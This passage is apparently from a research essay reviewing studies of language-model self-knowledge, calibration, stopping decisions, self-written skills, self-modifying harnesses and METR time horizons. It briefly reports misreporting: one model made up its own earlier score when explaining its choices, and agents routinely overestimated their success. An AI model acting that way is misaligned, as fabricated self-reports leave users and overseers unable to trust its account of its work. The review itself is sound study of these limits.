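Ackerman turned these ideas into games for language models. In the Delegate Game, the model sees a question and either answers it or hands it to a teammate, to get the team as many right answers as possible. The prompt first shows how the teammate did on 50 other questions. Ackerman had already tested each model alone on the same questions it sees in the game. A model that can sense its own uncertainty should mostly hand over the ones it got wrong in that earlier test. The questions covered advanced science and obscure facts, and were either multiple-choice or short-answer.

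A model could also do well by handing over questions that look hard to anyone. Ackerman therefore controlled statistically for features such as the question's subject, length, share of symbols and, for the science questions, human ratings of difficulty. For some models, Ackerman also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would get the question right.

After these controls, many models still tended to keep the questions they had got right, but none of the 17 models had a correlation above 0.3 on any of the four question sets. Baseline correctness therefore explained at most 9% (0.3 squared) of the remaining variation in a model's choices. Newer models generally did better, though few showed the effect on all four sets.

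Whether an answer was right is only a crude measure of how sure the model was. Some models also return the probability they gave to each option, from which Ackerman calculated the entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. It is zero when all the probability is on one option and highest when the four options are equally likely. For the best model, the correlation between entropy at baseline and the choice to answer or delegate was nearly 0.5 in size. A model cannot read these probabilities while it decides, because they come from the output of its last layer, so the result suggests that some earlier signal inside the model influences both the entropy and the choice. The correlation was weaker but still present when the model chose whether to delegate without producing an answer at the same time, so competition between the possible answers and the option to delegate can't fully explain it.

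Few models gained much from the signal. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's score above what the better player would have scored alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one question set and 8.6 on another. Several models handed over factual questions with numerical answers more often than other questions, although they were better than average at them. When Claude Opus 4.1 was free to explain its choices, it sometimes made up its own earlier score to justify them, which is a good reason to prefer choices to explanations as evidence.

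The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can predict its own answer. The model sees a question from the baseline test again, learns that its earlier answer was wrong and has to give a different one. It doesn't see the earlier answer, so it has to work out what it would have said. Models change some answers whenever the prompt changes, so Ackerman also ran a version that told the model its response had been lost in transmission. If a model changes a share c of its answers in the game and a share n in the neutral version, its score is

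(c − n) / (1 − n).

A model that changes 50% of its answers in the game and 20% in the neutral version scores 0.3/0.8, or about 0.38. Even the best models changed their answers only about half as much as they should have.

Ackerman also checked whether models could have scored above zero by guessing at random, picking options they thought implausible, or becoming more erratic. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini passed every check on both multiple-choice sets. They beat chance on questions they had first got wrong, tended to move to their second choice, and spread their probability no more widely than before. But all the models Ackerman could check were more likely to change an answer they had been unsure of. A person who imagined their own answer and avoided it would be more likely to change a confident answer, because those are the easiest to predict.

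Ackerman reports three limits on models' ability to judge their own knowledge. The ability is coarse, it depends on context, and it seems to differ in kind from human self-knowledge. On questions that models chose to answer themselves in the Delegate Game, their answers differed from their baseline answers nearly 30% of the time, so their uncertainty during the game may have differed from the uncertainty Ackerman had measured.

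### Calibration and discrimination

Most studies of agents ask the model for a probability of success and score it in two ways. Calibration is how well the stated probabilities match the actual rates of success. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The experimenter sorts the predictions into bins, such as 50–60% and 60–70%, and calculates

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |success rate in bin b − average confidence in bin b|,

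where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and N is the total. Zero is perfect.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates successes from failures. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures it as the probability that a randomly chosen success had higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Random confidence scores 0.5 on average, and perfect separation scores 1.

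Suppose two invented agents each parse ten reports and get the same six right.

| Agent | Confidence on the six it got right | Confidence on the four it got wrong | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 95% | 85% | 0.37 | 1 |

Agent A is perfectly calibrated, because it claims 60% confidence in every report and succeeds 60% of the time, but a user can't tell from its confidence which reports to check. Agent B is badly overconfident, yet a user who checked every report it rated below 90% would find all four errors. A simple formula could rescale B's numbers to make them accurate, but no formula could make A's numbers separate correct reports from wrong ones, because they are all the same.

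### Knowing what is hard for every model

A model can get a good AUROC without knowing anything about itself in particular. If some reports are hard for all language models, an agent could rank them correctly from a general sense of what such models find hard. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tried to separate self-knowledge from this general sense. They asked 20 models for a single yes or no on whether they could solve each question from six benchmarks, and compared the replies with what the models actually solved.

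Their main test checks whether, when one model claims it can solve a question and another claims it can't, the confident one does better. They measured this with Kendall's τ, which would be 0 if confidence didn't predict which model did better and 1 if the confident model always did better. The average was 0.037 on a set of factual questions and 0.025 on a set of olympiad mathematics problems. Even these small values disappeared when they compared only models with similar overall accuracy. This control matters because a model that always replies "no" and always fails would look well calibrated beside a strong model, without having judged any single question.

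One set of mathematics problems seemed to be an exception. The average effect there was 0.072, and it persisted when the models compared were equally accurate. But reasoning models often started solving a problem when asked whether they could, so their replies reflected the outcome of an attempt. Between two reasoning models, the effect was not statistically significant.

Moran and Whiting also took a representative model on each benchmark and asked it the same question 20 times. The average of all the models' replies usually predicted its success better than its own replies did. On the mathematics problems, the group's average had an AUROC of 0.742 for predicting GPT-4o's success, compared with 0.630 for GPT-4o's own replies. On legal questions, Gemini Flash's own replies scored 0.474, slightly worse than chance. A simple statistical model scored 0.788 using the question and counts of features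 in Gemini's written reasoning, including words such as "maybe" and "wait". The reasoning contained useful signs of doubt that the final yes or no didn't reflect.

This is compatible with Ackerman's findings because the two studies test different claims. Ackerman asked whether a model's choices follow its own uncertainty once the visible features of the question are accounted for. Moran and Whiting asked whether a model's statements contain anything that sets it apart from other models. A model with an internal sense of difficulty that most models share would pass Ackerman's test and fail theirs. Ackerman's controls do not rule this out, because what is hard for models may be easy for people. Adding other models' results as a control would help test for it. If GPT-4.1's choices in the Delegate Game followed Claude's mistakes as closely as its own, the game would be measuring shared difficulty.

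Moran and Whiting may also have missed a weak signal, because a single yes or no discards degrees of doubt. Ackerman found that choices in the Delegate Game usually tracked a model's entropy more closely than its stated confidence did. Shared difficulty is a weaker explanation for the Second Chance Game, since the model has to avoid one particular answer, though models may share favourite answers too. On present evidence, models have some usable sense of which questions they will get wrong, but much of it may be knowledge of language models in general. That could be enough for an agent to decide whether to ask its user for help, but it would be little use for deciding which of two equally good models should do the job.

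### Predicting success on longer tasks

An agent has more to predict because its success depends on a long series of actions, but it also gets evidence as it works. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested whether that evidence helps. They had three models attempt 100 difficult software tasks, then asked separate copies of the same models to estimate the chance of success. Some copies saw only the task and the original code, and others reviewed the finished change.

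| Model | Actual success | Average estimate after the work | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three were badly overconfident, and seeing the finished work didn't help them pick out the failures. If anything, they did worse after seeing it, though none of the differences is statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking change reassures the reviewer. In one case, the estimated chance of success before the work was 45%, and the main risk identified was that the agent might not know the exact name of a browser setting. The reviewer's estimate after reading the change was 82%, but the change failed.

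The models revised their estimates during a run. Claude's average confidence fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which was too pessimistic. But it fell slightly more in runs that succeeded than in runs that failed, and for the other two models the size of the fall was not significantly related to the outcome, so a drop in confidence was no use as a warning of failure.

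Asking the reviewer to look for bugs reduced GPT's calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30. Rescaling its original estimates with a formula reduced the error to 0.01, but rescaling can't change how the estimates rank the tasks. This left GPT close to agent A, with well-calibrated estimates that were still about as bad at telling its successes from its failures.

Training can improve these estimates. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to state at each step its confidence c that the whole run would succeed. The reward for the estimate was

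r = 1 − (c − Y)²,

where Y is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed. If the true chance of success is p, the average reward is 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)², which is highest when c equals p, so an honest estimate pays best. (The full reward also included a small term to keep confidence from collapsing to 0 or 1.) On simulated household tasks, training cut the calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 and raised the AUROC in the first few steps by between 0.05 and 0.10.

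Hathidara then separated two abilities that such a score combines. The trained agent could tell from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was much worse at telling a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task. This resembles Moran and Whiting's result because the agent mainly learned which tasks are hard. To decide whether to drop its approach and try another, an agent would need to know how its current attempt is going.

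### Knowing when to stop

An agent should be able to recognise when a task is impossible from the start. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) took tasks that several strong models could solve and removed the tools that every successful run had used. They told agents to judge whether each task was feasible and to stop if it wasn't. Nine models wrongly went ahead on between 23.5% (GPT-5.5) and 73.9% of the tasks. Splitting the work between a planner and an executor reduced the average rate from 54.6% to 17.5%. People who checked a sample found that up to 6% of the tasks might still be possible, so going ahead may occasionally have been right. An agent that gives up whenever a tool is missing would score perfectly on this test, but it would never have written the parser in the invented example.

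*AgentAbstain* (2026) guards against that by pairing each task an agent should refuse with a similar one it should carry out. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5% on the pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%. All 17 models succeeded on 36% of the tasks they should have carried out, but on only 9% of those they should have refused.

More often, a task is possible but the attempt goes wrong. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded runs by five models on puzzles, searches, software repairs and warehouse management. They replayed each run to the same model and asked at every turn how much more of its budget (such as tokens or money) it would need, or whether success had become impossible. In runs that failed, the models still judged success possible more than 70% of the time after spending 60% of the budget. Most warnings came in the last fifth of the run. Some of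 these failures may have been impossible to foresee earlier, but every model underestimated what it still needed more often than it overestimated it.

Even late warnings had some value. Stopping each run at the first "impossible" warning would have cut the tokens used in failed runs by 28% to 64%, but it would also have lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The models gave these warnings only because the researchers asked for them, and the decision to stop came from a rule outside the model.

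### Having a signal and not using it

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested this gap between monitoring and control experimentally in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*. Agents had up to eight actions to answer a question that needed two facts, using a search tool that sometimes returned only irrelevant paragraphs. After each result, the researchers asked the agent in a separate copy of the conversation whether the result was useful, so that the question could not affect the run.

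When the search tool failed, the agents judged its results useless 97–100% of the time, but usually kept searching. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and answered one of them. When the harness forced it to answer, it got 114 right from memory.

The agents may have judged search results useless without concluding that their own approach was failing. To test this, Zhang and colleagues also asked them to estimate their chances of success if they continued and if they answered immediately. Llama 3.1 8B answered at only 32 of the 595 points where its own estimates favoured answering. Showing agents a running count of their useless results did not help either. Telling the smaller models how many actions they had left made them answer, but mostly at the last possible moment, and they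 waited correspondingly longer when the limit was doubled. Among the models tested, only Claude Sonnet 5 decided when to stop based partly on the evidence without being prompted to.

A rule written by a programmer could act on the model's monitoring when the model itself did not. After five useless results in a row, the harness allowed the model only to answer. With this rule, every model succeeded more often when its tool had failed. Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate across all conditions, including those where the tool worked or recovered, rose from 50.1% to 59.8%.

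*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports almost the reverse. Models were offered a series of programming contracts that paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure. Their choices were roughly rational given their own estimates of whether they would succeed, but those estimates were too high, which made their choices worse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned from its failures to accept only about half the contracts, which raised its profits, although it got no better at telling which ones it could do. The two results may differ because the models were explicitly asked whether to accept each contract. An agent in a search loop keeps searching by default, and nothing requires it to reconsider.

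Control can also occur without monitoring. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) studied open models with 7 to 15 billion parameters, whose stated confidence didn't reflect errors in their reasoning as they made them. When the researchers inserted an expression of low confidence after an error, the models could go back and repair the error. When the researchers inserted one after correct work, the models also went back, and did substantially worse. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026), a benchmark built on Nelson and Narens's distinction between monitoring and control, describes this pattern as applying a blanket policy.

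*MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark of 16 models, concludes that agents need outside checks more than better self-knowledge. It estimates that about 562 of every 1,000 agent tasks would fail silently without an external constraint, and reports that adding one cut its measure of such failures by 76%.

### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can test whether a model has signals about its own state by changing that state and seeing whether the model notices. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) does this by "concept injection". The experimenters record a model's internal activity as it reads, for example, text in capital letters, and subtract its activity on ordinary text. They add the difference to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation and ask the model whether it notices an injected thought. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*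 (2026), Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected about 20% of injections, with almost no false alarms.

A model may have more of this ability than its answers reveal. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model normally denied that a concept had been injected, although its middle layers contained a clear signal of the injection, which faded towards the output. Giving the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised detection from 0.3% to 39.9%, and false alarms by only 0.6 percentage points. The model's guesses about which of nine concepts had been injected carried 1.05 bits of information, compared with about 3.2 bits for perfect identification of nine equally likely concepts.

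*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) scores noticing a disturbance separately from identifying it, because noticing is easier. The rest of what a model writes about the experience may be invented. These experiments show that some internal states can influence what a model reports, which answers the claim that such reports can only be imitation. They don't show that a model can sense that its parser is wrong, since that depends on the parser and the documents as much as on the model.

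### How much would better self-monitoring help?

Some people who work on AI alignment think that missing metacognitive skills explain much of why language models seem brilliant at single steps and incompetent at whole jobs. People constantly ask themselves how far they have got, what they are still unsure of and whether a result needs checking, but these habits become automatic with practice, so people rarely write them down. On this view, models learn grammar very well from text, reasoning fairly well, and how to manage their reasoning least well. If this is right, even modest training or better harnesses could bring large gains, because the models already have most of the other skills. The agents that kept querying a search tool they had judged useless fit this account well.

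Models' self-assessment doesn't improve in step with their competence. Lin and colleagues found only a weak correlation (about 0.35) between how often a model succeeded and how well it judged its chances. When Barkan and colleagues tested ten models on multi-step software tasks, GPT-4o was the weakest and the only one to become much less overconfident as it worked. Reasoning models were no better at judging themselves than the others. Agents have become much better at long tasks without a matching improvement in self-knowledge, so a lack of self-knowledge can't have been their main obstacle.

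That objection has a limit, because comparing different models does not show how better monitoring would affect any one of them. Zhang and colleagues' rule comes closer to testing this, and it raised success, but in a setting where the agent often already knew the answer and only had to stop searching. In many of the runs that Lin and colleagues recorded, the agent lacked the ability to complete the task, so recognising failure sooner would only have saved tokens. Hathidara's training made a model's confidence far more accurate, but Hathidara reports only that task success did not fall. Poor self-monitoring therefore probably explains more of agents' wasted effort and unnoticed mistakes than of their failures to solve hard problems.

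## Whether agents improve from their own experience

An agent that finishes a job leaves a record of what worked and what didn't. Many systems try to turn these records into skills, which are stored packages of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent can load for later tasks. Suppose the invented agent finished its 200 reports and saved the advice "look for pages scanned sideways before writing the parser". If the advice helps only when the agent processes the same reports again, the agent is reusing a solution. If it helps with new reports in the same format, the agent has learned something about that kind of task. By the P(n, k) criterion, the agent has learned to learn only if it also masters later formats in fewer attempts.

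### Writing skills before and after trying the task

In *SkillsBench*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents 84 tasks from 11 fields and checked every result with an automatic test. They ran seven combinations of model and harness, first without skills and then with skills that people had written. These skills had to give guidance for a whole class of tasks and could not contain file names, values or commands that would give away a test task. They also ran five of the combinations in a third condition, in which the agent wrote relevant procedures for itself before starting.

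Over 7,308 runs, the human-written skills raised the average success rate by 16.2 percentage points, from 24.3% to 40.6% (figures are rounded). The gain was 4.5 points in software engineering and 51.9 in healthcare. The skills made results worse on 16 of the 84 tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, solved more tasks with skills (27.7%) than the much larger Claude Opus 4.5 solved without them (22.0%).

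The skills that agents wrote for themselves did not help overall. The five combinations averaged 21.0% with them and 22.3% without. Only Claude Opus 4.6 improved, and GPT-5.2 lost 5.6 points. Some skills were too vague to be useful, such as advice to process the data with pandas, a software library, without naming the functions to use. In specialised fields like manufacturing, agents often failed to recognise that they needed special knowledge.

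This is weak evidence about whether agents learn from experience, because they wrote their skills before trying the task or seeing any feedback. A skill could therefore only restate what the model already knew. Lei, Wan and colleagues (2026) raised this objection in *SkillEvolBench* and built a benchmark in which agents write their skills after trying the task.

Its 180 tasks form 30 families, and the tasks in a family share a procedure, such as collecting every record from an online service that returns them one page at a time. The agent first attempts three learning tasks. After an attempt, a separate model call takes a summary of the run and the test results, and may write or revise a skill. The harness then freezes the skills and gives the agent three harder tasks from the same family. In one, the need for the procedure is easy to miss within a larger request. Another offers a shortcut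 that would pass a superficial check, and the last requires several skills at once.

Lei and colleagues tested ten models. When the models revised their skills only after failures, their success rate on the harder tasks averaged 2.56 percentage points lower than without skills, and eight of the ten did worse. When they could revise after every attempt, the average was 0.44 points higher than without skills, which is less than half a task out of the 90 each model faced. On these tasks, then, self-written skills gave little or no benefit even when models could revise them using feedback.

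When agents that had revised their skills after failures retried the original learning tasks with the finished skills, their success rate was about four points higher than that of agents without skills. This shows reuse on tasks they had already seen, but the benefit didn't carry over to new tasks in the same family.

Records of past runs carried over better than skills did. Agents that received condensed records of their earlier attempts, instead of skills written from them, solved 37.6% of the harder tasks, compared with about 35% for agents with no memory. Lei and colleagues conclude that models lose useful detail when they turn a run into a skill. In LaMer, reflections worked better than records of past attempts, but the models in SkillEvolBench had not been trained to write useful summaries.

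The harder tasks may be an unfairly severe test. Even human-written skills lowered success on these tasks by 2.4 points when the agent could not revise the skills, whereas Li and colleagues found a 16-point gain. SkillEvolBench deliberately left gaps in those skills and chose tasks that would expose them. At work, an agent's next task is usually more like its last one, so a skill that fails on these tasks could still be useful.

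### A hundred tasks in a row

Three learning tasks give an agent little experience. In *ContinualSkillBench*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) put agents through sequences of 100 tasks in law, finance, healthcare, office work and mathematics, ordered roughly from easy to hard. After each task, the agent saw an evaluation of its work and could then create or revise skills. For comparison, the same agent did the same tasks with its memory wiped before each one. The table gives the average score over the five fields, on a scale from 0 to 1.

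| Model | Memory wiped before each task | Tasks in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.55 | 0.61 |

Scores rose in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and field. But an agent working in sequence has its earlier conversations and the evaluator's feedback as well as its skills, and any of these could have raised the scores. Guan and colleagues therefore ran the two stronger models in three of the fields with the same history and feedback but no way to write skills. The average score was 0.469 with the memory wiped, 0.585 with the history alone, and 0.582 with the history and skills. Neither model gained on average from maintaining skills. This fits Suppa and Kopčan's finding that agents did about as well when they discarded their tools.

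The results behind the averages differed by kind of task. Where the answer had to match exactly, skills improved the score in five of six comparisons and tied in the sixth. On open-ended work, agents did better with the history alone in five of six, possibly because a written procedure held them too closely to their earlier solutions. This comparison did not include GPT-4o, so it is unclear whether weaker models benefit from maintaining skills. GPT-4o wrote more skills than GPT-5.3-Codex but used them less often, mostly because it kept separate notes on single tasks instead of merging them.

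The agents learned in the ordinary sense from working in sequence, since they did better on tasks they hadn't seen before. Some of what they learned may have been quite narrow. On healthcare questions with a short fixed answer, GPT-5.3-Codex's score rose from 0.32 to 0.86, with or without skills. A jump that large could mean that the feedback taught it what form of answer the evaluator accepts more than it taught it medicine. The results also don't show faster learning, because they compare averages over whole sequences. A plain plot of scores over time couldn't show it either, because the tasks get harder along the way.

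*EvoClawBench* (Peng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives agents an easier version of the problem. The agent does a task, writes a skill from the record and grade of that attempt, and then repeats the task in a fresh workspace. A higher score the second time would show that the agent can reuse a skill on the same task, but not that it can transfer the skill to a different one. These are the scores, in per cent, for five models in a harness called nanobot.

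| Model | No skills | Skill written before any attempt | Second attempt, with a skill from the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.1 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 91.0 | 92.9 | 94.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.7 | 87.4 | 89.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 77.8 | 4.8 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 56.5 | 59.9 | 54.3 |

A technical fault in the second run is a more likely explanation for DeepSeek's collapse than bad skills, because DeepSeek wrote no skills after its first attempts and should have scored close to 78% again. In the other harness, OpenClaw, two models that had written no skills also fell to around zero on the second attempt. In the remaining seven combinations, scores changed by between −2.1 and +3.5 points on the second attempt, with one run per task, and MiniMax-M2.7 gained the most. These changes are small for agents repeating a task whose grade they had already seen, though the models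 that started above 90% had little room to improve.

In a control experiment on four tasks, agents scored 54.2% without skills, 58.3% with a skill they had written in advance and 74.1% with an empty skill file. An empty file can't teach anything, so the differences mainly reflect how much scores vary between single runs on so few tasks. On 12 tasks, the full procedure cost $4.13, compared with $1.26 for doing the tasks once. Runs with a finished skill were no cheaper than runs without one, so reusing the skill would never recover the extra cost.

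### Why skills help when they do

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, studied how skills change an agent's behaviour. From 8,135 trial records they built 528 matched sets of three runs. In each set, the agent faced the same task with no earlier experience, with cleaned-up records of earlier runs, and with a skill distilled from those same runs. A language model then read the logs and labelled how each skill had affected the agent. In 65.7% of the runs with a skill, the skill gave the agent a steadier procedure, for example by specifying which setup steps to take, in what order, and what to check. In only 4.5% did it supply knowledge the agent had lacked. These figures include failed runs, so they describe how agents used skills, not why they succeeded.

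The kinds of failure that became rarer are better evidence, because they come from comparing runs with and without a skill. The table shows the percentage of runs with each kind of failure.

| Failure | No earlier experience | With a skill |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up the software environment | 5.3 | 0.2 |
| Output in the wrong format | 7.4 | 3.2 |
| Faulty algorithm | 8.3 | 7.4 |
| Solution never properly tested by running it | 12.5 | 11.7 |

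Skills nearly eliminated setup failures but did little for agents that had chosen the wrong method or never tested their work. They also introduced a new problem, as agents misapplied or ignored the skill's guidance in 10.0% of runs. Agents succeeded in 61.9% of runs with a skill, 59.1% with no earlier experience and 55.9% with the records. The six-point lead of skills over records is barely statistically significant (95% interval 0.8 to 11.4 points), and the lead over no experience is under three points.

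Such skills mostly help an agent do reliably what it could already do some of the time. For example, the invented agent might save the advice to list the programs on a machine before trying to download anything, and would then waste fewer steps on the next offline machine. For routine work, this may be the improvement that matters most. But the advice wouldn't help the agent work out a format it had never seen or notice that its finished tables were wrong.

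The two studies had different results on whether a skill is better than a record of past runs, which may be because their tasks differ. A skill leaves out failed attempts and side issues, which only distract an agent when the same procedure will work again. When the task changes, as it does in SkillEvolBench, the agent may need some of the omitted detail.

The study also shows that learning from experience depends heavily on knowing which attempts worked. Jiang and colleagues had models write skills from three successful runs and two failed ones. When the outcomes were labelled, Gemini 3.1 Pro then solved 74.6% of a set of command-line tasks. Without the labels it solved 40.0%, fewer than the 50.0% it solved with no skill. In a benchmark, an automatic test supplies the labels. An agent at work often has to judge for itself whether it succeeded, and Kaddour and colleagues found that agents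 badly overestimate their success. An agent that mistakes a failure for a success may write a skill that makes its later work worse. I therefore expect poor self-monitoring to limit how much agents learn from experience, even where it does little harm to the current task.

Jiang and colleagues found that agents succeeded about as often when far fewer of the skills they used were correct for the task. The agents chose from a pool that contained the correct skills among others. As the pool grew from 5 skills to 100, the share of correct skills among those the agents used fell from 29.6% to 3.3%, while the success rate rose from 36.4% to 39.3%. Related skills may have been nearly as useful as the correct ones, or the agents may have relied on skills less than it appears from their logs.

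Missing knowledge probably matters more when a skill comes from outside the agent. The 51.9-point gain in healthcare that Li and colleagues found is hard to explain by steadier procedure alone. *OPENSKILL* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that searches documentation, code repositories and the web for missing knowledge on each task, and drafts skills from what it finds. The system also builds its own tests from facts it can check independently, such as the known number of rows in a public dataset. It then tries the task, repairs the skills and repeats this up to three times, without seeing the official tests.

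On SkillsBench tasks, this procedure raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 25.5% to 43.6% and GPT-5.2's from 25.0% to 42.1%. With human-written skills, the two models scored 44.5% and 44.8%. Models can therefore write skills nearly as good as human-written ones, which the original SkillsBench result seemed to rule out. But people designed the procedure, including when to search, test and stop. The system also built each skill for the same task it was later tested on. The procedure is a good way to prepare for a known task, but these scores don't show that the preparation would help with a different task.

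The same experiments suggest caution about results for single models. Yan and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 write skills in one pass from what it already knew, and its score rose by 7.2 points. Li and colleagues had found that the same model's score fell by 5.6 points in much the same condition.

### Learning where prior knowledge is little help

Models already know a lot about office work and command lines, which makes it hard to tell learning from recall. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, tested people and models in unfamiliar worlds. Their benchmark, AutumnBench, has 43 small grid worlds in which coloured objects follow hidden rules. The player first explores for as long as they like, with no goal or score. The player then takes a test, which may be to predict a hidden part of the grid, report when a rule has changed,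 or bring the grid into a given state.

People did better than all five models on every type of test. The five were leading models from 2025, including Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. The comparison favours people somewhat, because the human score for each problem is the 80th percentile of 20 attempts, while each model had a single attempt. Warrier and colleagues chose that percentile because many of the 517 people they recruited online didn't seem to be trying very hard.

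The models' mistakes are visible in the logs. Players could reset a world to its starting state, then repeat a sequence of moves with one change. People used resets in every world and tended to replay similar moves afterwards. Claude never reset in 31 of the 43 worlds. Models also rarely waited to see what would happen if they did nothing. In the tests, they sometimes recognised that an observation contradicted the rules they had inferred, but still based their prediction on those rules. This resembles the behaviour of the agents that kept querying a search tool they had judged useless.

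*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which measured how efficiently models and people choose experiments in AI research, gives a very different impression of more recent models. The model describes an experiment, a fixed coding agent runs it and reports the results, and the model decides what to try next. It has up to 40 hours of computation on a single high-end chip. The eight tasks, which include selecting training data and fine-tuning models, are new and unpublished. At least two experts attempted each task with the same coding agent and limits, 24 in all, and the best attempt on each task set the standard.

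Efficiency here is the computation the expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the computation the model needed. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the average cost of an expert's attempt. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores, regardless of the computation used, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no recent acceleration.

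Choosing the next experiment well usually requires learning from the last one, which the AutumnBench models did badly. The TasteVal results may differ because the models are a year newer or because the setting is more familiar. TasteVal's tasks are new, but AI research makes up a large part of models' training data, and nothing comparable exists for the grid worlds. A model that made an excellent first guess would also score well on efficiency without learning anything from its experiments. One could check this by giving the model uninformative results and measuring how much efficiency it lost.

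Even if Opus 5.5 learns well within a task, it starts each run with no memory of earlier ones, so TasteVal can't show that experience with one research problem helps with another. The improvement from one model to the next comes from the developers' training, not from anything the models remember.

### Agents that change how they improve

The strongest candidates for learning to learn are systems that change how they improve. The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 rewrites its own harness. It reads the logs of its failures on programming problems, proposes a change to its own code, and runs the changed version on those problems. It keeps the working versions in an archive, including mediocre ones, and any of them can become the starting point for another change. The system's score on a set of SWE-bench problems rose from 20% to 50%. The changes included better tools for viewing and editing files,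 and a step that generates several solutions and picks one.

By itself, that rise shows only that the system became a better programmer. It might also have become better at improving itself, because rewriting a harness is a programming task. The system's creators tested this with a version in which the original agent made all the changes, however good its descendants became. Progress was slower than in the full system, as one would expect if the improved agents were also better at making improvements. This is closer to evidence of faster learning than anything in the skill benchmarks. But the comparison is expensive to repeat, and a difference between single runs could be luck.

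The gains carried over to other models and programming languages, but the tasks were all still programming. Skill at programming wouldn't obviously make an agent better at improving a system that reviews scientific papers. A 2026 successor called Hyperagents addresses this by letting the agent also edit the procedure that proposes changes. Its developers applied it to programming, reviewing papers, designing rewards for simulated robots and grading mathematics solutions. The agents added a lasting memory and a way to track their own performance, and improvement procedures developed in some of these fields later produced better agents in another.

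LaMer, which trains a model over several attempts at the same puzzle, puts the improvement in the weights instead. The table compares the three.

| System | What changes | What people fixed | Evidence from new domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The harness | The model, the test problems and the rules for keeping and choosing versions | Other models and programming languages |
| Hyperagents | The harness and the procedure for changing it | The model, the tests and most of the search | Improvement procedures helped in a field they were not developed in |
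| LaMer | The model's weights | The games, the rewards and the number of attempts | A higher success rate on an unseen type of household chore |

Only Hyperagents directly tests whether a better way of improving carries over to a new field. Its result meets much of the criterion for learning to learn, though the paper covers only a few fields, and people chose a reliable way to score attempts in each. Without those scores, the system would have to judge for itself whether a change had helped.

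These systems' edits may also be less original than the label suggests, as most edits in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* were. A memory and a record of performance are standard features that a human engineer would think of early. An agent that adds them learns faster afterwards, but it may soon run out of such additions. A system whose tenth change to its own procedure helped as much as its first would be evidence against this.

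## How far agents get on long tasks, and where they get stuck

In the invented example, a failed installation delayed the agent by a few minutes because it found a way around it. If it hadn't, it would not have finished the job. Long jobs contain many such obstacles, so a modest difference in how often an agent recovers can determine whether it finishes.

Let p be the chance of an error at each step, r the share of errors that the agent repairs, and n the number of steps. If a single unrepaired error ruins the job and errors are independent, the chance of finishing is

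S = (1 − p(1 − r))ⁿ.

If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps (p = 0.01) and repairs none of them (r = 0), it gets through 500 steps 0.7% of the time. If it repairs nine errors in ten, it succeeds 61% of the time, and the task length it has an even chance of completing rises from 69 steps to 693. Making a tenth as many errors would help exactly as much, because p and r enter the formula only through the product p(1 − r). You therefore can't tell from completion rates alone whether agents make fewer errors or repair more of them.

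### METR's time horizons

The best-known measurements of long tasks come from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has agents attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve of the form

log(P / (1 − P)) = α − β log₂ t,

where P is the agent's chance of success and t is the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which P is one half. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the horizon describes the difficulty of the task, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

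*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025 and is doubling about every 3.6 months.

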